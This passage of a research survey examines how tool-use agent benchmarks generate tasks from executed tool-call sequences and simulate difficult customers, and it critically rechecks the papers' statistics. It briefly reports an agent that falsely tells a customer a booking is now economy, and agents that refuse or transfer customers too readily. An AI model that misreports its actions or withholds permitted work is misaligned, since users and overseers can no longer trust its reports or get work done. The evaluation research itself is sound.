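People still do much of the work. Language models drafted a description of the telecom business, then the code, databases and tests, and people corrected the code until it passed. People also refined the tools, policy and faults together. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that adding a new field of business still depends heavily on human experts. The generator saves people from writing and checking each of the 2,285 combinations, but they still have to think of every fault.

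Language models wrote the agent's troubleshooting guide from the finished tasks and their solutions, so it lists the likely causes of each problem and what to do about them. An agent can work through these one by one. Real support staff also meet faults that no manual covers, and the telecom scores provide little evidence about how an agent would handle those.

Finally, tasks from one library resemble one another, as tasks from one template do. An agent that mishandles roaming will tend to fail every task that includes a roaming fault. Keren and colleagues found more varied sequences of tool calls in tasks they generated by another method. The resemblance is a particular problem for developers who improve an agent on some of the tasks and test it on the rest. A random split would put the same faults on both sides, and the agent could do well by recognising them. Reserving a few whole groups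 of faults for testing would make the test harder and more informative.

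## Writing tasks backwards from a sequence of tool calls

The telecom generator can only combine faults that somebody has already listed, each with its repair. Most shop customers make requests, such as cancelling an order for a lamp, rather than report faults. A tester who wants a thousand such requests will probably have a language model write them, and will then need the correct outcome for each.

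The obvious method is to write the request first, have a second model (the solver) carry it out, and store the result as the label. Suppose the solver handles the kettle customer's request by cancelling the lamp and redirecting the kettle, but also changes the address in her profile. Unless somebody notices, the wrong profile becomes part of the label, and every agent that correctly leaves the profile alone scores 0. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trajectory2Task* that the solver's ability limits the quality of these tasks, because its mistakes count as the truth. This will happen more often on harder tasks, and an agent that is better than the solver may lose points for correct actions.

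The request may also have no solution. Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) note in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* that a request can sound plausible and still need a tool that doesn't exist or arguments that no tool accepts.

Working backwards avoids both problems. The generator first runs a sequence of tool calls on the database and saves the final state as the label. A model then writes a request that those calls would satisfy. The label is reachable because the calls produced it, but the request can still fail to match the calls. If the calls redirect the kettle order and the model writes only "I've moved, please change my address", an agent that reasonably updates the customer's profile will fail. Such mismatches are easier to find, though, because a checker only has to compare a paragraph with a handful of calls, not solve the task.

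*SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training agents, lists several methods that start from executed calls, including one that explores real online services and derives tasks from what it observes. A method can choose the tools first and still rely on a solver for the answer. *EnvFactory* (2026) describes a generator that samples a chain of tools and writes a request from it, but then has agents attempt the request several times and stores the best attempt as the answer. The stored answer then depends on those agents and on whatever picks the best attempt.

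### From a run to a request

Wang and colleagues use the retail domain of *τ²-Bench*. They start with a graph of its tools, in which an arrow links one tool to another if the first tool's output can be an input to the second. For example, looking up a customer by email returns the customer ID needed to look up a profile, and the profile contains the order numbers needed to look up orders. A random walk along the arrows then selects a sequence of tools in which each can supply an input to the next.

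A language model called the explorer receives 12 tools, a customer's profile and an example of an earlier run. It makes one call at a time without a customer taking part, starting with the customer lookup and using each result to choose the next call. The runs average 12 steps and have a limit of 20. A program then discards any run that did not change the database, transfer anyone to a human or calculate something a customer would want to hear, because it leaves nothing to score.

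Another model writes a request for each remaining run. It is told to write one that would lead an agent to the same actions, and every change to the data must correspond to something the customer wants. Finally, a judge model scores the request and the run together from 1 to 10 for realism, necessity (the run does everything required and makes no other changes) and correctness.

In one published example, the explorer looked up a customer by email, cancelled a pending order, browsed some products and changed the address in the customer's profile. In the finished request, the customer asks to cancel the order because the items are no longer needed, and then to update the shipping address "for future orders". From those last three words, the agent can tell that it should change the profile and not an order already placed. The judge gave the task 9, 7 and 8. The 7 was for necessity, because the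 browsing doesn't affect the final state.

The explorer is told to imagine a small scenario before it starts, so the method isn't purely backwards. But the label records what the explorer actually did. If it planned to exchange a keyboard but cancelled the order instead, the customer in the resulting task will ask for a cancellation.

Executing the calls shows only that the tools accept them, and the shop's tools don't enforce all of its policy. The published prompts for the explorer and for the ordinary validity check don't include the policy document, so a run could contain a change that the policy forbids but the tools allow. The second model would then write a request for that change, and an agent that rightly refused it would fail the task.

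Of 1,000 explorations, 912 passed the program's filter. Wang and colleagues had a model write three candidate tasks from each, one for each type of difficult request, for a total of 2,736. The judge accepted 1,099 (40%). One person reviewed a sample of 20 tasks and agreed with the judge on 16. The judge had wrongly rejected three of the others and wrongly accepted one. The review is too small to show how many of the 1,099 labels are wrong, since the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

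### Vague, changing and impossible requests

In the 473 ambiguous tasks, the customer leaves out something essential, such as the order number, and supplies it only when the agent asks. This variation changes neither the run nor its label.

Ouajdi and colleagues vary the wording in a similar way for questions about business data and music. They executed 3,203 sequences of tool calls, of which 2,587 were valid, and a model wrote three requests for each valid one. The most explicit request states what to do and with which items, the next omits some details, and the vaguest gives only a general aim. Using the same stored run for all three is riskier than in the shop's version because the agent can't ask a customer for missing details, and a vague aim may have several good solutions besides the stored one.

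In the 279 changing tasks, the customer's goal shifts or grows. The run has already fixed the outcome, so the model has to invent an earlier wish for the customer to abandon, such as returning an item before deciding to exchange it. The label then holds as long as the agent hasn't acted on the earlier wish. But the judge also accepts a task as "changing" if the customer has two unrelated requests, such as cancelling an order and changing an address. The kettle customer's task therefore counts as changing, although she knew from the start what she wanted. As a result, scores on these tasks partly measure how well agents handle several requests in one conversation.

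The 347 infeasible tasks need a different kind of label. In these tasks, the customer wants something that the tools or the policy rule out, such as cancelling an order that has already arrived. A final-state check would be of little use, because an agent that does nothing also leaves the database in the correct state. Instead, the model that writes the request also lists the actions the agent must take and those it must avoid. For the delivered order, the agent must read the order's status and must not call the cancellation tool. It succeeds only if it takes every required action and no forbidden ones. Unlike a final-state check, this rule catches an agent that tries to cancel the order and gets an error from the tool.

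However, one model writes these lists and another checks them, with no execution to confirm them. The infeasible tasks therefore lack the protection that working backwards gives the other tasks. The locked SIM cards in the telecom tasks raised the same problem.

A worked example in the prompt for writing infeasible tasks shows how such a list can go wrong. A caller who can't prove their identity wants to return an order and learn the refund amount, and tries to convince the agent that the identity check has already happened. The example correctly forbids the return, but it requires the agent to open the order and tell the caller the refund amount. An agent that followed the shop's policy and refused to open the order for an unidentified caller would fail the task.

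### Scores with each type of request

Wang and colleagues ran every task three times, and the table gives average success rates. In their "general" condition, they reused the ambiguous tasks but let the customer volunteer the missing details. The row for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from the first version of their paper, where they also name Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model that generated the tasks and played the customer.

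| Agent | General | Ambiguous | Changing | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.4% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.5% | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.1% | 73.7% | 62.7% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.5% | 60.2% | 60.5% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 56.0% | 58.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.7% | 25.9% | 48.3% | 39.7% |

The difference between the general and ambiguous columns is a robustness drop in the strict sense, because only the customer's behaviour changes. The three smallest models lost between 12 and 22 points when the customer waited for questions. The larger ones lost almost nothing, and Qwen3-32B did very slightly better, although Wang and colleagues write that every model got worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average fell by less than 3 points, but it helped customers who withheld details less consistently from one conversation to the next, and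 its pass^3 fell from 75.5% to 67.0%.

The other two columns don't allow this comparison, because the changing and infeasible tasks are different tasks that passed different filters, and the infeasible ones have their own scoring rule. Qwen3-235B's drop from 77.5% to 60.2% with changing requests could be due to the changes of mind or to tasks with more to do. Qwen3-4B scored slightly higher on changing tasks than in the general condition, which is hard to explain if changes of mind are the main difference between the two sets of tasks.

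A fair comparison would be easy to build, since the runs already exist. For each task in which the customer's request changes, a model could write a second version in which the customer states the final request at the start, and both versions could be scored against the same label. The comparison would also need newer agents, because all six date from 2025 and their successors may handle such customers much better.

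### Training on the generated tasks

The same method can produce training material. Wang and colleagues built a new shop database so that the training tasks wouldn't repeat the test data, and had a strong model attempt tasks of all four kinds. They then fine-tuned (trained further) the two smallest Qwen models on the 2,872 successful conversations.

| Success rate, before → after | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
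|---|---|---|
| General | 47.7% → 72.0% | 69.0% → 73.6% |
| Ambiguous | 25.9% → 68.6% | 56.0% → 69.6% |
| Changing | 48.3% → 58.5% | 58.5% → 61.8% |
| Infeasible | 39.7% → 57.8% | 34.0% → 57.6% |
| Original retail tasks of *τ²-Bench* | 36.3% → 53.2% | 43.6% → 58.2% |
| Original airline tasks of *τ²-Bench* | 18.7% → 31.3% | 20.7% → 28.7% |

Wang and colleagues describe the gains as largest for changing and infeasible requests, but in their figures the changing tasks improved least for both models. On infeasible tasks, the number of Qwen3-8B runs that failed only because the model took a forbidden action fell from 267 to 55, while the number that failed only because it missed a required action rose from 200 to 311. Wang and colleagues suspect the model now holds back too readily. Some of those failures could also come from faulty lists, since a model that has learned to refuse early will fail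 whenever a list requires an unnecessary lookup.

The airline results are the most interesting because all the training conversations came from the shop. With only 50 airline tasks, neither model's gain would be convincing alone. But both models improved, and pass^3 rose from 14% to 24% for each, so they plausibly learned general habits such as asking for missing details. The airline tasks still use the same software and similar simulated customers, so the models only had to transfer those habits to a fairly similar setting.

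The generated tasks were evidently much easier for Qwen3-8B than the retail tasks that people wrote for the same benchmark. The table shows that, before training, it solved 69.0% of the generated tasks in the general condition but only 43.6% of the human-written ones. One likely reason is that the method favours clear requests, both when a model writes them and when the judge decides which to keep.

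### What successful runs leave out

Another objection to starting from successful runs is that they contain too few refusals. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LOGIGEN* that tasks built from them seldom bring a customer's wishes into conflict with the rules, so agents get little practice at recovering when the system rejects an action. The infeasible tasks of Wang and colleagues partly meet this objection, but only by giving up the executed label.

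Zeng and colleagues divide the work among three models. The first writes the policy into the database as constraints, so that the database rejects forbidden changes. The second creates starting data close to a limit, where conflicts are likely. The third finds a working sequence of tool calls by trial and error, and the final state of the database becomes the label.

The labels here also come from executed runs, although the paper presents its method as the opposite of working backwards. The advantage is that execution now tests the policy as well as the tools, but only the policy's rules about data. For example, a database can block the cancellation of a delivered order, but it can't check whether the customer agreed to a cancellation. If the first model misreads the policy, every task that depends on the faulty constraint will contain the same error.

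The method produced 20,000 tasks in eight domains, and training on them raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on *τ²-Bench* from 40.7% to 79.5%. This gain clearly shows that the tasks are useful for training, but it is weaker evidence that their labels are correct. A model can learn from data with some wrong labels, whereas each wrong label in a test directly distorts the score.

### Choosing the sequences first

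An explorer also tends to take the actions a language model is most likely to produce, and human authors repeat patterns too. The 50 airline tasks in *τ²-Bench* have only 30 different gold tool sequences. Keren and colleagues' method, TASTE, therefore chooses varied sequences first, then writes the customers, data and requests to fit them. They used it to build τ^c-Bench, which has the same number of tasks as *τ²-Bench* in each domain (50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom).

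The sequences come from an n-gram model, a simple language model that chooses each item by looking at the few items before it. Here the items are tool names, and the model looks at the previous two. It keeps two tables of counts: C⁺ for combinations in plausible sequences and C⁻ for combinations in implausible ones. For a tool t that follows context c, each table gives a smoothed share

S±(t | c) = (C±(c, t) + λ₀) / (Σ C±(c, t′) + N λ₀),

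where the sum covers all N tools and λ₀ = 0.1 prevents shares of zero. The probability of choosing t is then

P(t | c) ∝ [S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c)^λ]^β.

The weight λ, set to 1, controls how much the implausible sequences count. The exponent β starts at 3, keeping the sampler close to the combinations with the best record, and falls to about 1.3 during training, allowing more variety.

Suppose an agent has just read a reservation and cancelled it. In the plausible sequences, a compensation certificate came next six times and a change of flights never did. In the implausible ones, the counts were one and nine. With β = 1, the sampler is

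(6.1 / 1.1) ÷ (0.1 / 9.1) ≈ 500

times as likely to choose the certificate. This makes sense, since a cancelled booking has no flights to change.

Training starts with the gold sequences of the existing tasks and continues for 3,000 attempts. In each attempt, the sampler proposes a sequence and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judges whether a realistic customer could lead to it. A plausible sequence adds to C⁺. If the sequence is implausible, Gemini also marks the calls at fault, and only the combinations ending in those calls add to C⁻.

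When Keren and colleagues picked airline tools uniformly at random, a language model judged 6.7% of the sequences plausible. Using counts from the existing tasks alone raised this to 16.7%, and the fully trained sampler reached 86.7%. These rates are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests small samples, but the improvement is too large to be chance. Because the sampler was trained on judgments of this kind, the improvement mostly shows that it learned to produce sequences that a language model approves.

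Customers in tasks written to fit a sampled sequence of tool calls might not behave like real ones. In a published retail task, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time claiming to have closed it by accident. The sampled sequence contained the same call three times, so the model that wrote the task had to invent a reason for the repetition.

### From 2,000 sequences to 278 tasks

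The trained sampler produces 2,000 different sequences per domain, each with at most 15 calls. To choose among them, Keren and colleagues measure the distance between two sequences as the smallest total weight of edits that turn one into the other. Inserting or deleting a call has a weight of 1. Replacing a call has a weight of 0.33 if the two tools do similar work, 0.66 if they only share a type (both read data or both change it), and 1 otherwise. For example, the distance between "read the reservation, search direct flights, change the flights" and "read the reservation, search one-stop flights, change the flights, send a certificate" is 1.33, which is 0.33 for replacing the flight search plus 1 for adding the certificate. The ordinary edit distance would be 2, because every replacement has a weight of 1.

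A clustering method then groups similar sequences and picks the sequence in each group that is closest to the others. If Gemini rates it implausible, the next closest replaces it. For each chosen sequence, Gemini writes a customer with detailed instructions and creates the database records the calls need. Wang and colleagues' explorer is limited to the customers and orders the shop already has, whereas TASTE can invent data to fit any sequence.

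Sampling and clustering cost about $10 per domain, and writing, checking and hardening cost about $2.50 per task. The total was $725. The table compares the result with a corrected version of *τ²-Bench*.

| *τ²-Bench* → τ^c-Bench | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold calls per task | 2.84 → 11.36 | 4.82 → 10.66 | 4.53 → 6.50 |
| Average edit distance between gold sequences | 3.76 → 8.42 | 4.89 → 7.07 | 4.32 → 5.50 |
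| Share of tool combinations that are distinct | 0.37 → 0.78 | 0.39 → 0.65 | 0.38 → 0.71 |
| Average edit distance between shortest successful runs | 5.20 → 8.34 | 4.18 → 6.70 | 6.63 → 7.05 |

Much of the largest headline gain, a 124% rise in edit distance for airline tasks, comes from length. The new gold sequences are four times as long, so they have more calls to edit. When Keren and colleagues compared TASTE with sequences that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna wrote directly, at identical lengths, the edit distances were almost equal (3.51 and 3.34).

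The share of distinct combinations is better evidence, because longer sequences usually repeat themselves more, which would lower this share. Instead, it roughly doubled in the airline and telecom tasks. TASTE also scored 0.84 on this measure, compared with 0.49 for GPT-6 Luna. The new tasks therefore cover more ways of combining tools, but Keren and colleagues didn't compare these combinations with the ones that real customers require.

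### A verifier with incomplete hints

Each new task must pass several checks. A program confirms that the records exist and that the gold calls run without errors, and a language model looks for conflicts with the policy. Then a verifier agent tries to solve the task by talking with the simulated customer.

The verifier gets the gold calls in shuffled order, with about 30% of the arguments in each call masked, so it still has to obtain the missing details and work out the order. An agent given the complete list could copy it without listening to the customer, and one given no hints might fail a valid task just because it was hard. If a task fails and repairs don't help, the generator rewrites it or takes another sequence from the same group.

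Keren and colleagues tested the verifier on the original hand-written tasks, some of which later proved faulty. The test set has 50 airline tasks, 8 of them invalid, and 86 retail tasks, 9 invalid. The verifier's precision, the share of accepted tasks that are valid, was 1.0 for airline and 0.97 for retail. Its recall, the share of valid tasks that it accepts, was 0.75 for airline and 0.83 for retail.

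These precisions are less impressive than they look because most of the tasks were valid. Accepting every task would give a precision of 42/50 = 0.84 for airline and 77/86 = 0.90 for retail. The verifier improves on that, but the evidence comes from only 17 faulty tasks. The retail figures imply that it accepted 2 of the 9 faulty ones. It rejected all 8 in the airline set, but a verifier that accepts 30% of faulty tasks would still reject all 8 about 6% of the time.

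Precision also depends on how many faulty tasks come in. Suppose half of the newly generated tasks were faulty, and the verifier accepted 83% of valid tasks and 22% of faulty ones, as in retail. Its precision would then be

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.22) ≈ 0.79,

and about one accepted task in five would be wrong. The earlier checks presumably remove many bad tasks first, so the real share is probably lower. But the test doesn't support Keren and colleagues' conclusion that any task which passes is almost certainly valid.

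The verifier can show that a label is reachable, but because it has hints, it can't show that the customer's words lead to it. If the kettle customer's gold calls included a change to her profile that her instructions never mention, the verifier would see that call among its hints, make it and pass the task. An agent without hints would leave the profile alone and fail. The manual review is more informative on this point. Keren and colleagues examined all 15 tasks that no tested agent had solved and found every one valid.

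### Making the tasks harder

The first version of each task is deliberately easy, with a customer who explains everything in order. Gemini 3 Pro then plans ways to mislead the agent. It adds decoy records to the database and rewrites the customer's instructions, but leaves the gold calls unchanged. If the harder version fails the checks, the generator tries a milder one, and as a last resort it keeps the easy task.

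In one airline task, the easy customer gives both reservation numbers, names the right credit card and asks for a $50 certificate for a delay. The harder customer makes the agent find the reservations and has two similar bookings to the New York area. He insists on paying with a card that isn't in his profile and demands $150, claiming that three people were delayed. An agent that checks each claim against the database should still make the original tool calls.

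When Gemini hardened the airline and retail tasks in this way, the success rates of two agents fell by 36–55%. When GPT-5.2 rewrote the tasks, the rates fell by 16–37%, so Keren and colleagues chose Gemini. The benchmark's difficulty therefore depends partly on which model rewrote the tasks.

Some agents scored much lower on the finished benchmark. With GPT-5.2 as the customer, Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 82% to 56% on airline tasks, from 87% to 55% on retail and from 94% to 61% on telecom. Keren and colleagues summarise the results as a fall from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61, but the 0.28 is a pass^3 score, and the lowest average success rate was 34%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 8 to 13 points in each domain, and DeepSeek 3.1 stayed at 47% on retail tasks when Gemini played the customer. These differences changed the agents' ranking.

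None of these falls is a robustness drop, because the tasks changed. The new tasks also need more calls, and within the benchmarks agents scored 13 to 20 points lower on long tasks than on short ones. Even the comparison of easy and hardened versions mixes the effects of the harder customer and the decoys, but a tester could separate them by running each without the other.

### Adding noise around a correct call

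*Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates such changes more carefully. Its method, COVERT, starts with a simple request, one tool, the correct call and the correct answer, then makes one kind of change at a time. If the correct call fetches Tesla's share price, for example, the request might refer to the company indirectly, or the agent might have to choose among several similar tools.

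The correct call and answer stay the same under four of the six kinds of change: extra tools, indirect requests, unusual output formats and irrelevant text around the output. A program can score these by exact comparison. The other two kinds, false or failed tool outputs and requests that no tool can satisfy as they stand, require a different response, such as reporting the failure or asking for a missing detail. A language model has to judge that response, and Xu and colleagues haven't yet measured how well its judgments match people's.

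The simulation is also much simpler than the shop. It returns a stored output for the correct call and an error for any other, so an agent has no database to damage. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way improved from 56.5% to 59.9% on one test of tool calling and from 53.0% to 59.3% on another, but its score on the multi-turn part of the first test fell from 15.6% to 14.9%. Xu and colleagues had expected little improvement there, because their simulation doesn't model tasks in which each step depends on the state left by earlier steps.

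## Making simulated users behave differently

Training makes language models clear, polite and helpful, so they are bad at playing impatient customers. A model told only what the kettle customer wants will usually state both requests in full sentences and answer every question. Researchers have tried four ways to change this behaviour without changing the task. They write the behaviour into the instructions, alter the model's internal activity, copy the habits of real people, or have a program search for lifelike personas. The reported drops in agent success vary widely, partly because not all of these methods ensure that the agent can still reach the correct outcome.

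### Written rules and personas

The simplest way to vary a simulated user's behaviour is to add a sentence such as "you are impatient" to its private instructions. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* instead uses rules that determine when and how the customer misbehaves. Its four behaviours come from marketing research and from records of real conversations with chatbots. The last column of the table gives the average change for five agents on 157 τ-bench tasks, each run four times.

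| Behaviour | How the simulator produces it | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable services | Adds three wishes that no tool can fulfil, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option | −3.0 points |
| Tangents | Adds small talk based on a random persona, and complains if the agent ignores it | −7.0 points |
| Impatience | Abuses, threatens or hurries the agent after it reports a failure, or when it has all the facts but hasn't finished | −2.9 points |
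| Incomplete messages | Shortens messages drastically or cuts them off at a random point | −1.9 points |

The simulated customer's anger builds up as a real customer's might. Each trigger makes an outburst more likely, and after the first outburst the customer stays cynical until the end. The tracker described earlier still makes sure that the customer passes on every fact, so the agent can still reach the correct outcome. The researchers left out eight tasks in which the correct outcome is a transfer to a human, because agents transferred difficult customers too readily and would have passed those tasks for the wrong reason.

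Part of the drop comes from a limit of 30 steps per run. All five agents apologised far more often to impatient customers, which used up steps. GPT-4.1-nano tended to ignore small talk, so customers complained, and many of its runs then reached the limit. The researchers found that 30 steps were enough to finish the tasks with every kind of customer, but the drop might be smaller in a shop without such a limit.

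Testing one behaviour at a time can hide a weakness. Incomplete messages lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score on τ-bench by 0.1 points and impatience lowered it by 0.4, but a simulated customer with both habits lowered it by 7.4. On MultiWOZ, a second benchmark that involves booking trains, restaurants and hotels, the same pair lowered the score by 12.6 points. When the researchers merely described both habits in the prompt, instead of using rules to produce them, the MultiWOZ score fell by 1.1 points. Nine annotators found the rule-based customers more realistic in about 70% of comparisons with the prompted ones. They compared two simulations, so their preference doesn't show that either resembles a real customer.

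Agents trained only on conversations with cooperative users are especially likely to fail with difficult ones. A small Qwen model trained on successful MultiWOZ conversations with cooperative users succeeded with 91.6% of such users but only 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. Training that included equal shares of the four difficult behaviours raised success with users who asked for unavailable services to 85.7%, and success with cooperative users also rose slightly.

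*DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang et al., 2026) uses full personas instead of rules, with a detailed character for each of five decision-making styles taken from psychology. On average, seven agents succeeded 70% of the time with spontaneous or intuitive customers, 67% with rational ones, 65% with dependent ones and 57% with avoidant ones. Intuitive customers, who answer vaguely and go by feeling, were no harder to serve than rational ones, who are precise. Avoidant customers, who are reluctant to give details, were much harder.

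Drift-Bench's headline result, a drop of about 40%, comes from putting faults into the request itself, such as a changed value or a false assumption, and forbidding the agent to ask about them. The personas play no part in it. The simulated user knows the original intention, so an agent allowed to ask can still find out what the customer wants. Without asking, the agent can't tell that a value has been changed, so some of the 40% probably reflects tasks whose correct outcome it had no way to work out.

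*ECom-Bench* (2025) uses simulated customers who are calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague, in all eight combinations. GPT-4o solved 58.3% of the tasks with the easiest customer and 40.0% with the hardest. Anger alone lowered the success rate by 3.3 percentage points, impatience by 10.2 and vagueness by 13.3. But the testers picked these 20 tasks because personas had a strong effect on them, so the drops on ordinary tasks are probably smaller.

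### Steering the model from inside

A model's tendency to be helpful weakens the effect of a written description. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method called TraitBasis, which changes the model's activations while it writes. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes for every token (a word or part of a word). Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes how to find the pattern for a character trait by comparing the activations when a model displays the trait with those when it doesn't. TraitBasis applies this approach to four traits of difficult customers: impatience, confusion, scepticism and incoherence.

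To find the direction for impatience, they take four pairs of replies to the same prompts. The replies in a pair have the same meaning, but one is impatient and the other is calm. If pᵢ is the average activation over the tokens of the impatient reply in pair i, and qᵢ is the average for the calm one, the direction is

v = ¼ × [(p₁ − q₁) + (p₂ − q₂) + (p₃ − q₃) + (p₄ − q₄)].

Averaging over several pairs cancels differences that have nothing to do with impatience. When the model writes the customer's next message, the simulator replaces each activation h in the chosen layer with

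h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the trait. Suppose a layer had only two numbers and v was (0.6, −0.1). With α = 2, an activation of (0.2, 0.7) would become (1.4, 0.5). To combine traits, the simulator adds several directions, each with its own strength. Five annotators chose the layer for each trait by reading sample conversations and picking those in which the trait was clearest.

The main advantage of TraitBasis is that the trait lasts. Annotators compared the first four and last four customer messages of each conversation. With Llama-3.1-8B, the trait faded in 94% of conversations that used written prompts. With TraitBasis, it faded in 23%, stayed level in 25% and grew stronger in 52%. When He and colleagues repeated the TraitBasis test with Qwen3-8B, the trait faded in 63% of conversations, so much of the advantage depends on the model.

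How well the traits combine is less certain. Human annotators recognised both traits in 62.5% of TraitBasis conversations and 37.9% of prompted ones, but a language model judge recognised both in 21.7% of TraitBasis conversations and 70.4% of prompted ones. He et al. trust the human annotators because they think the judge favoured customers who used obvious keywords. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found that the directions for different personality traits aren't independent, so turning up one trait may change another.

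He et al. then gave the steered customers τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, along with 35 new telecom and telehealth tasks. The table shows the percentage change in each agent's retail success rate.

| Agent | Sceptical | Confused | Impatient | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | +0.2% | −5.4% | −2.6% | −0.5% |
| GPT-4o | −29.2% | −34.2% | −25.9% | −22.9% |
| Kimi K2 | −21.9% | −45.7% | −31.2% | −21.4% |
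| GPT-5 | −23.3% | −44.1% | −62.6% | −28.3% |

He and colleagues summarise the average degradation as 4% to 20%, but their detailed results vary more widely. Averaged over the four traits, the loss on retail tasks ranges from 2% for GLM-4.5 to 40% for GPT-5. Across all agents and domains, confusion lowered scores by 22%, impatience by 18%, scepticism by 14% and incoherence by 12%. These percentages are relative to the original score. For example, GPT-4o solved 55% of retail tasks with the unsteered Llama customer, so its average loss of 28% would be about 15 percentage points.

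Steering leaves the goal in the customer's instructions, but TraitBasis has no tracker to ensure that the customer passes on the facts. In one published airline task, Omar Davis wants to move all his business-class bookings to economy. His instructions describe him as angry but willing to cooperate. Without steering, he confirms a list of five bookings, and the agent, Kimi K2, passes the task. With steering, he asks why he should give any details and says his user ID is the only thing he will cooperate with. The agent then changes one booking, mistakenly sets its cabin to "business", and reports that it is now economy, after which the customer ends the conversation.

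The wrong cabin and the false report are clearly the agent's errors, but the customer also contradicted his instructions and left with four bookings untouched. He et al. argue that such a customer gives the information if the agent persists. That may be true in many runs, but the success rates don't show how often a competent agent could have reached the labeled outcome.

A trait may also change what the customer wants. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examines this problem in tests of recommender systems, where a trait that should affect only behaviour also affects the simulated user's tastes. A sceptical kettle customer might decide she doesn't trust the shop with her new address, so the label would no longer match what she wants.

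### Profiles of real people

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) starts from records of what people wrote, whereas the previous methods start from a trait the tester has chosen. GPT-4o wrote a profile for each of 7,275 users in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each profile contains up to 15 commands for the simulator, most with examples from the user's messages. For example, one command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, with a quote of the user doing so. The simulator also receives whatever is known about the user's age, education and other circumstances.

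To test the profiles, Zhu and colleagues simulated 600 real conversations with and without them, after removing any examples that came from the conversation being tested. GPT-4o judged whether the simulated user matched the original on five dimensions. The profiles raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%.

That average includes technical knowledge, which matched in 93% of cases with or without a profile. On the other four dimensions, which cover personality, writing style, the way users share information and the pace of the conversation, the match rate rose from about 7% without a profile to 33% with one. WildChat's users are younger and better educated than the general population, and they were asking a chatbot for help with tasks such as homework. They may write differently when they have a problem such as a lost airline booking.

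Zhu and colleagues then used the profiles on τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and six different models as the customer. They first had a language model remove emotional directions such as "be insistent". The baseline customer received only the facts and the goal, while the others also received a random profile.

| Model playing the customer | Airline, without → with profile | Retail, without → with profile |
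|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% → 41.3% | 77.2% → 74.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.0% → 46.0% | 50.9% → 56.6% |
| GPT-5 | 48.0% → 44.7% | 77.2% → 71.6% |
| Llama 3-70b | 54.0% → 44.0% | 69.3% → 63.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 38.0% → 45.3% | 63.2% → 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 52.0% → 49.3% | 72.8% → 76.3% |
| Average change | −3.2 points | −3.5 points |

The averages conceal changes from +7.3 to −15.5 points, and most of these are within the range of chance. Zhu and colleagues ran the profile condition three times with different random profiles. The best and worst runs differed on average by 8.0 points for airline and 5.9 for retail. The expected range of three normally distributed results is about 1.7 standard deviations, so a single run has a standard deviation of roughly 4.7 points for airline and 3.5 for retail. If the single baseline run is equally noisy, the standard error of each change is

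standard deviation × √(1 + 1/3),

or about 5.5 and 4.0 points. A change needs to be about twice as large, roughly 11 points for airline and 8 for retail, to stand out from chance. Of the 12 changes, only the 15.5-point drop with gpt-oss-20b does.

Even that drop is hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues write that gpt-oss-20b ignores the system messages that contain the profile. If so, the habits of real people can't explain that model's result. Without it, the average retail drop shrinks to 1.1 points, while the airline drop grows to 5.3. With all six models included, the 95% confidence intervals based on the spread between models are about −10 to +3 points for airline and −12 to +4 for retail, and both include zero. These results therefore don't establish that ordinary variation in how people write makes an agent's work harder, though it may well do so slightly.

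The simulated customer also causes some of the failures. In one airline task, the customer is supposed to ask for a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. With a hesitant profile, the customer agreed to cancel at the first offer, so an agent that did as he said failed the task. In another task, a terse customer told the agent to cancel the bookings "as listed" without saying which two he meant, and the agent cancelled four. The agent should have asked, but the profile had also led the customer to omit a fact that the correct outcome depends on. A third customer wrote "GIMME A REFUND PLS" when he wanted compensation, and the agent took this as a request to cancel. The profile prompt gives writing style the highest priority, which makes such conflicts with the task more likely.

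### Exaggerated directions

τ-bench's own instructions contain directions about emotion, and models follow them very differently. When a task described the customer as extremely distraught, Llama 3-70b wrote stage directions such as "*sobbing*", while GPT-4o simply said it was upset. With the directions in place, GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters, compared with 514 without them. Zhu and colleagues call this directive amplification and conclude that it makes scores incomparable between simulators.

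After they removed the directions, the agent's retail success rate rose with all six simulators, from 61.4% to 68.4% on average. They see this as evidence that the exaggeration creates artificial difficulty, but the sizes of the gains don't fit that explanation well. The agent gained most, 16.7 points, with GPT-4o, which hardly exaggerated, and only 1.8 points with GPT-5-mini, which changed its behaviour dramatically.

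The language model that separated emotion from facts may have made some tasks easier in other ways. For example, an instruction to insist on something can be part of the user's goal as well as their tone. The evidence that models exaggerate is therefore stronger than the evidence that exaggeration causes the lower scores.

### Personas found by search

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) also uses records of real people, but it doesn't copy individuals. Its method starts with a small program that writes personas for any task. A language model repeatedly edits the program, and the method keeps the versions whose simulated customers behave most like real ones. The personas add instructions about tone, pace and when to reveal facts, while the goal, database and success criteria stay the same.

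The method scores each version of the program as

score = λ × human-likeness + (1 − λ) × coverage.

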